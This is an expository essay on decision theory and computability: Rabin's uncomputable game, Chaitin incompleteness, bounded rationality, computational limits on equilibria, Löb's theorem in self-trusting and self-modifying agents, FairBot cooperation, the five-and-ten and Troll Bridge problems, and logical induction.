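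Reading the conditionals correctly does not fully settle the three-move game. What Bob would do if Ann continued depends on what he would then believe, and we can't infer those beliefs from the payoffs or from the assumption that both players are rational. We could add a rule for revising beliefs, but publicity would then require that the rule not be undermined when everyone knows it. Suppose everyone knows that Bob will respond to a surprise by giving a credence above 1/3 to Ann's continuing again. He will then continue, so a rational Ann will continue at the start and stop at the last move, and Bob's expectation will have misled him. If the known rule is instead that Bob treats surprises as slips, he would stop, so Ann stops at the start and nothing happens to show that the rule is mistaken. Publicity therefore gives backward induction some support, but only if Ann is rational, and Bob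 would have reason to doubt that if she continued.

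## Solutions that cannot be computed or proved

In the three-move game, what Bob should do depended on what he would believe about Ann. In other problems, the answer doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, but the decider still can't work it out, however clever she is and however long she has. These problems test the fifth reading of the requirement, computability.

A function is computable if some program can give its value for any input after finitely many steps. Addition is computable, and so is the function that gives the nth digit of pi. Mathematicians define computability exactly using Turing machines, which are idealised computers with a finite program and unlimited memory.

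The halting problem is to tell whether a given program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, sketches the proof. If some program could always tell, we could use it to write another program, H, which reads the text of any program and stops if and only if that program would run forever on its own text. If we then ran H on its own text, it would stop if and only if it ran forever, which is impossible.

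Half of the problem is easy, since we can find out that a program stops by running it. We can even list all the programs that stop. We run the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, and so on, writing down each program when it stops. A set is enumerable if some program, left running forever, lists exactly its members. Every member of the set eventually appears on the list, but if a number has not appeared yet, we can't tell from that alone whether it ever will.

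### Rabin's game

Michael Rabin used an enumerable set in 1957 to construct a game with three moves. Bob names a number i. Ann hears it and names a number j. Bob then names a number k, and he wins if

g(k) = i + j.

Otherwise Ann wins. All the numbers are positive whole numbers, and both players know the computable function g, whose values g(1), g(2), g(3) and so on list the members of a set S. So if i + j is in S, Bob can win by finding its place on the list, and if it is outside S, Ann has won.

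Rabin chose S to be a simple set, a kind of set that Emil Post had discovered. A simple set is enumerable and leaves out infinitely many numbers, but any program that lists infinitely many numbers must list some of the set's members.

We can build an example from the theory of compression, which Shen (2015) surveys in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity of a string of 0s and 1s is the length of the shortest description from which a computer could print it in full, written in a fixed general-purpose code. A string of a million zeros has a very short description, but most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. Let S be the set of strings whose complexity is less than half their length. We turn each string into a number by putting a 1 in front and reading the result in binary, so 01 becomes 101, which is 5.

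- A program can list S by decoding all possible descriptions in parallel and printing each string that turns out to be more than twice as long as its description.
- Infinitely many strings are outside S, because there are far more long strings than there are descriptions half as long.
- No program can list infinitely many strings outside S. If one could, its text together with the words "the first string on the list with over a billion digits" would be a short description of a string that has no short description. (If the program's text is itself enormous, a larger number than a billion will do.)

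In *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, Calude and Jürgensen report a similar fact about strings that cannot be compressed by more than a fixed amount.

Ann has a winning reply to every i. Infinitely many numbers are outside S, so at least one of them, t, is larger than i. She wins by naming t − i.

But no program can choose her replies for her. Suppose a program computed a winning reply f(i) to each i. Then the numbers

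1 + f(1), 2 + f(2), 3 + f(3), …

would all be outside S. They would include infinitely many different numbers, because i + f(i) is always larger than i. So a program could list infinitely many numbers outside S, which is impossible.

In his review of Rabin's paper, Suppes (1958) explains that the result is surprising because classical theorems guarantee that one of the players has a winning strategy. He also reports that if the players repeat the game and Ann always follows the same program, Bob can discover how to beat her after finitely many plays. If he has a copy of her program, he can search for an i and a k such that g(k) = i + f(i).

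### Replies that nobody can prove to win

The result so far concerns only a single method that covers every i, since for any one i a trivial program prints a winning reply. The requirement, however, is that Ann can know that a particular reply wins.

Suppose the decider relies on proofs from a fixed list of axioms. The axioms are consistent and let her check any finite calculation, and a program can list everything that follows from them.

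1. If a number is in S, Ann can prove that it is, by computing g(1), g(2) and so on until the number appears.
2. If she could also prove that the same number was outside S, the axioms would be inconsistent. So every number that she can prove to be outside S really is outside it.
3. A program can list these numbers by going through all the proofs.
4. No program can list infinitely many numbers outside S. So Ann can prove only finitely many numbers to be outside it.

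Let N be the largest of them. If Bob names N or any larger number, i + j will be above N whatever Ann says. Some of her replies win, but she cannot prove that any particular reply wins.

Gregory Chaitin discovered this form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) states Chaitin's theorem for any consistent theory of this kind that contains a certain weak fragment of arithmetic. Shen estimates very roughly that, for most natural choices of code, nobody can prove in ordinary arithmetic or set theory that a particular string has complexity above 100,000. To prove that a string of more than about 200,000 digits is outside S, Ann would have to prove that its complexity is above 100,000. So Bob only has to name a number with more than about 200,000 binary digits.

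This is a counterexample to accessibility if a sound reply is one that wins and Ann can know that a reply wins only by proving it from her axioms. Unlike the bet on the thousandth digit of pi, it holds even for Sugden's ideal players, since there is no theorem for them to know. It also differs from the two-box case because Ann's knowledge does not affect which replies win.

One reply is that her knowledge may go beyond any one list of axioms. If she accepts stronger axioms, she can prove more numbers to be outside S, but still only finitely many. If a program can generate all the stronger lists, and all of them are true, we can combine them into one list and repeat the argument. She could also add the axiom that some particular number is outside S, but she would need to know that this was true. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* reports that no algorithm can take any suitable theory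 and find a string whose complexity is higher than can be proved in that theory. The reply therefore works only if people can learn facts about S in a way that no program could reproduce, and nobody has shown that they can.

### Tossing a coin at Bob

A second reply is that the sound choice for someone with limited powers of reasoning is the one with the best odds. Ann can get excellent odds by tossing a coin. She picks a length n, at least 100, such that every string of that length stands for a number larger than i. She then tosses the coin n times, writes down the results as a string of 0s and 1s, and names the j that makes i + j equal to the number the string stands for.

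There are 2ⁿ strings of length n, but fewer than 2^(n/2) descriptions less than half that long. With 100 tosses, the chance that her string is in S is therefore less than 1 in 2⁵⁰, which is under one in a thousand trillion. She can prove this before she tosses the coin. Shen makes the same point about a million tosses, which will almost certainly produce a string with a complexity above 100,000, though nobody will be able to prove that the string's complexity is that high.

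Ann can know that tossing the coin is an excellent idea. Whether she then knows that her number is outside S is a question like whether someone knows that her lottery ticket will lose. By this standard of soundness, she doesn't need to know it, just as the person with the umbrella doesn't need to know that it will rain.

No number of tosses gives her the best odds, because a larger number would always give her a slightly better chance. If tossing takes no effort, every option is worse than some other, so none maximizes expected utility. If each toss takes a little effort, she can look for the point at which another one isn't worth it, or she can stop at 100 because that is plainly enough.

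### Would an ideally rational decider solve the halting problem?

Some people conclude from cases like these that ideal rationality is beyond any computer. A decider could be allowed to bet, on any program, that it will stop or that it will run forever, getting 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. If she always made the winning bet, she would be solving the halting problem, which no program can do. Poonen explains why proofs can't always settle which bet wins. If people could prove from some fixed list of true axioms whether each program stops, a program could solve the halting problem by searching through the proofs. So for any such list, some programs run forever although nobody can prove it from those axioms.

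This argument assumes that an ideally rational decider makes the winning bet. If she should instead make the bet that her credences favour, she doesn't have to solve anything, but we then need an account of what her credences should be.

Another response keeps the demanding ideal but asks only that a program can approach it. To judge whether another program ever stops, a program can start with the answer "runs forever" and change it to "stops" if the other program stops. It changes its answer at most once, and its final answer is always right. Similarly, in Rabin's game, Ann can start with the smallest number above i and move up to the next one each time her current number appears on the list. She will eventually settle on a winning reply, but she will never know that she has, and she has to give Bob an answer at some point.

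Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, lists what the standard picture of a rational person assumes, including a clear view of all the options, a complete ranking of them and an unlimited ability to calculate which is best. Economists have traditionally defended this picture by saying that people need only behave as if they met these assumptions. A shopper who always spends a third of her money on food behaves as if she were maximising a certain utility function, even if she has never heard of utility. This is a good defence of a theory that predicts what she will buy, but it doesn't help someone who wants to be told what to do, because she can't follow the advice to behave as if she had worked out the answer.

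Herbert Simon, who began publishing on bounded rationality in the 1950s, proposed that we judge the procedure a person uses, given her limited time, memory and skill. One procedure he described is satisficing, in which she decides what is good enough and takes the first option she finds that meets this standard. Ann satisfices when she stops at 100 tosses. She can know that she has followed the procedure, and she can often know that it serves her well. But somebody has to decide what counts as good enough and how long to spend deciding. If a procedure is sound only when it is the best one available, finding it is another decision problem, usually harder than the first.

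Rubinstein also examines a game in which each player hands over a program, and each program can read the other's text before it chooses a move. These are Ann's payoffs:

| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: up | 3 | 1 |
| Ann: middle | 1 | 0 |
| Ann: down | 0 | 2 |

If Ann's program never stops, she plays middle, and if Bob's never stops, he plays right. No program for Ann gives a best reply to every program that Bob might choose. Like Zambrano's evil twin, Bob's program can work out what Ann's will do against it, then play right if she plays up and left if she plays down. If her program picks middle or never stops, she plays middle, which is never a best reply.

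The result depends on what happens when a program fails to stop. If the default moves are in equilibrium, Ann can use a program that runs Bob's and replies to whatever it does. If the calculation never stops, both players get their default moves, and each is a best reply to the other. Rubinstein doubts that the general result matters much for bounded rationality. He thinks ordinary limits on time, program size and what a player can observe cause more interesting difficulties. Simon read a draft of Rubinstein's book and complained that it contained armchair models with almost no empirical support.

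### Impossible and too slow

A repeated game can have a best reply that no program can play. Knoblauch proved this in the 1990s for the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with players who care about their average payoff. Nachbar and Zame proved a similar result for players who care more about early rounds than late ones. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) describes both results and the technique behind them.

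In a simplified version, we number all programs. In certain very rare rounds of the game, Bob treats Ann's move as her answer to a question: if program n stops when it runs on its own number, does it print 0? Cooperating means yes and defecting means no. In the background, Bob keeps running the programs he has asked about. He cooperates in every round until one of them stops and shows that Ann's answer was wrong, and then he defects forever. If a program never stops, either answer is safe.

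Ann does best to defect in ordinary rounds and answer every question correctly. The questions are so rare that they don't affect her average. But if a program gave all her answers, we could write a second program that takes any n, works out Ann's answer about program n, and prints 1 for yes and 0 for no. The second program has a number too, and Ann's answer about that program is wrong. So Bob eventually catches anyone who relies on a program.

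No trivial program can print the right answer in this case, because the answer is an infinite series of moves. Yet Ann knows what the best strategy is, if "answer every question correctly" counts as naming it. She is in the same position as Jackson's doctor, who knows that it would be best to give whichever drug is the cure.

Fortnow and Whang later showed that, in the same game, a program can quickly play a strategy to which no program has even an approximately best reply. Dargaj and Simonsen prove that, with average payoffs, this problem arises exactly when the most a player can earn in a round depends on what her opponent does. It cannot arise in repeated matching pennies, because Ann can win 1 by matching whichever side Bob's program shows, so she only has to compute his next move.

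A program can, however, always find a Nash equilibrium of a finite two-player game whose payoffs are whole numbers or fractions. One method is to guess which strategies each player uses with positive probability, then solve simple equations and inequalities to see whether an equilibrium fits the guess. If each player has two strategies, there are 3 × 3 = 9 guesses to try. If each has 50, there are about 10³⁰, and a computer that tried a billion a second could need 40 trillion years.

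Cleverer methods exist, but nobody knows one that is fast for every game. In 2006, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two-player games. PPAD is a class of problems that resemble following a path through a huge maze with no forks. The path must end somewhere, so a solution exists, but following the path may be the quickest way to find it. A fast method for finding equilibria would give us a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, though nobody has proved that it doesn't. Two-player zero-sum games are an exception, and computers solve very large ones quickly.

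Solutions that take too long to compute are a weaker objection to the requirement than solutions that cannot be computed at all. If a friend gives the players an equilibrium of the game with 50 strategies each, they can check it quickly by working out what each strategy would earn, so they can know that it is an equilibrium even if they could never have found it. In Rabin's game, if a friend gives Ann a winning reply, she cannot check that it wins. But Nash wanted the players to deduce the solution themselves, and a deduction that takes trillions of years is as useless to players with a deadline as an impossible one.

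### Trusting one's own proofs

A decider might accept that she can't solve every problem and settle for a method she can trust, such as believing only what she can prove. She would then like to know that whatever she proves is true, but a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to this.

Let T be a list of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let P be any statement. Löb's theorem says:

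If T proves "if P is provable in T, then P", then T proves P.

The proof uses the sentence L, defined as "If L is provable in T, then P." Suppose T proves "If P is provable, then P."

1. If L is provable, then so is "if L is provable, then P", because that is what L says.
2. If L is provable, then "L is provable" is provable too, since one can check the proof.
3. So if L is provable, P is provable.
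4. By the assumption, if P is provable, then P. So if L is provable, then P.
5. But that is L itself. We can carry out steps 1 to 4 inside T, so L is provable.
6. By steps 4 and 5, P. We can carry out this step inside T as well, so T proves P.

To show from T that everything provable in T is true, we would have to prove "if P is provable, then P" for every statement P. By Löb's theorem, we could then prove every statement, including 0 = 1. So if T is consistent, we can't prove "if P is provable, then P" from T for every P. We can prove it only for statements that we can already prove, where we don't need it.

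This does not refute accessibility. If Ann uses axioms she knows to be true to prove that an option is best, she can know that it is best without also proving that her proofs never fail. She may have good reason to think that they never do, but she can't get all of that assurance from the same axioms. Löb's theorem counts against the stronger demand that the decider have a general method and be able to prove, by that method, that the method is sound.

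The stronger demand matters to anyone who must rely on future reasoning. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers a machine that is about to rewrite its own program. The machine would want to be sure that whatever it proves afterwards will be true, but it can't establish this even for its current reasoning. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that build successors very like themselves. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarises the argument, an agent can prove that its successor's theory is consistent only if that theory is weaker than the agent's own. A series of agents that insisted on such proofs would therefore reason less and less well. *Paradoxes of rational agency* describes two ways to avoid this, in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls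 below a fixed level of deductive power.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects that successful AI systems rely on statistical learning rather than proof. Later work has moved in that direction. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason with probabilities, and they sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would preserve their properties over time. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) still uses logic, and looks for systems of belief in which the obstacle doesn't arise.

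Löb's theorem can also help players cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies programs that can read each other's source code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If there is a proof that both cooperate, both will find it and cooperate, and Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version for programs with limited time and memory.

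### Five dollars or ten

The same reasoning can lead a program to make a bad choice that it has proved to be the better one. In the five-and-ten problem, a program must take either $5 or $10. Suppose that it first looks for a proof of this statement:

P: If it takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0.

If the program finds a proof of P, it takes the $5. If a long search finds none, it takes the $10. Suppose P has a proof. Then the program takes the $5 and gets $5. It doesn't take the $10, so "if it takes the $10, it gets $0" is automatically true, like the claim in Bonanno's example that green would bring 15. So if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, P is provable, and the program takes the $5.

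The program goes wrong even if its axioms are perfectly true, because P doesn't tell it what would happen if it took the $10.

*Issue with the 5 10 problem* questions the step from "P is provable" to "the program takes the $5", because a program that considers several kinds of proof might first find a proof that taking the $10 yields $10. This doubt is reasonable for programs in general, but the step holds for this program because of how it searches, so the argument is a warning about certain designs.

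A program could instead be ready to defy a proof about its own choice. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that this leads to a different problem, called Troll Bridge. Crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0, but if the program crosses and its axioms are inconsistent, a troll will destroy the bridge, for a loss of 10. The program can prove that if it proved that crossing ends badly and crossed anyway, its axioms would be inconsistent and the troll would destroy the bridge. It can therefore prove that if there is a proof that crossing ends badly, crossing does end badly. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that crossing ends badly, so it never crosses, even though the bridge is in fact safe.

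*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* suggests that a decider should not infer an option's value from supposing that she chooses it. This is close to Bonanno's own repair, and it leaves open where else she should get that information.

### Odds for mathematical claims

A decider can act on credences without a proof, which seems to avoid both problems. But standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so she needs a theory of logical uncertainty to determine what her credences should be before she has done the calculation.

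In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed the logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it reasons. No efficient betting strategy with limited losses can win an unlimited amount by betting at its odds. If no fast program can find a pattern in the digits of pi, the inductor's probability that a distant digit is a 7 will approach 1/10 long before anyone could compute the digit. This supplies the odds that the second reply to Rabin's game needed, but only for a reasoner who has had enough time, and the theory doesn't specify how much time that is.

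Logical induction does not solve the five-and-ten problem. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers a program that takes whichever sum has the higher expected payoff according to a logical inductor. With some logical inductors, the program never learns to take the $10. If the inductor's initial estimate is that taking the $10 will bring nothing, the program takes the $5 every time, so it never produces the evidence that would correct the estimate. It would learn if it occasionally took the other sum at random. That is acceptable when a mistake costs $5, but not when a mistake could be fatal, such as when a person is deciding whether to eat a berry that may be poisonous.
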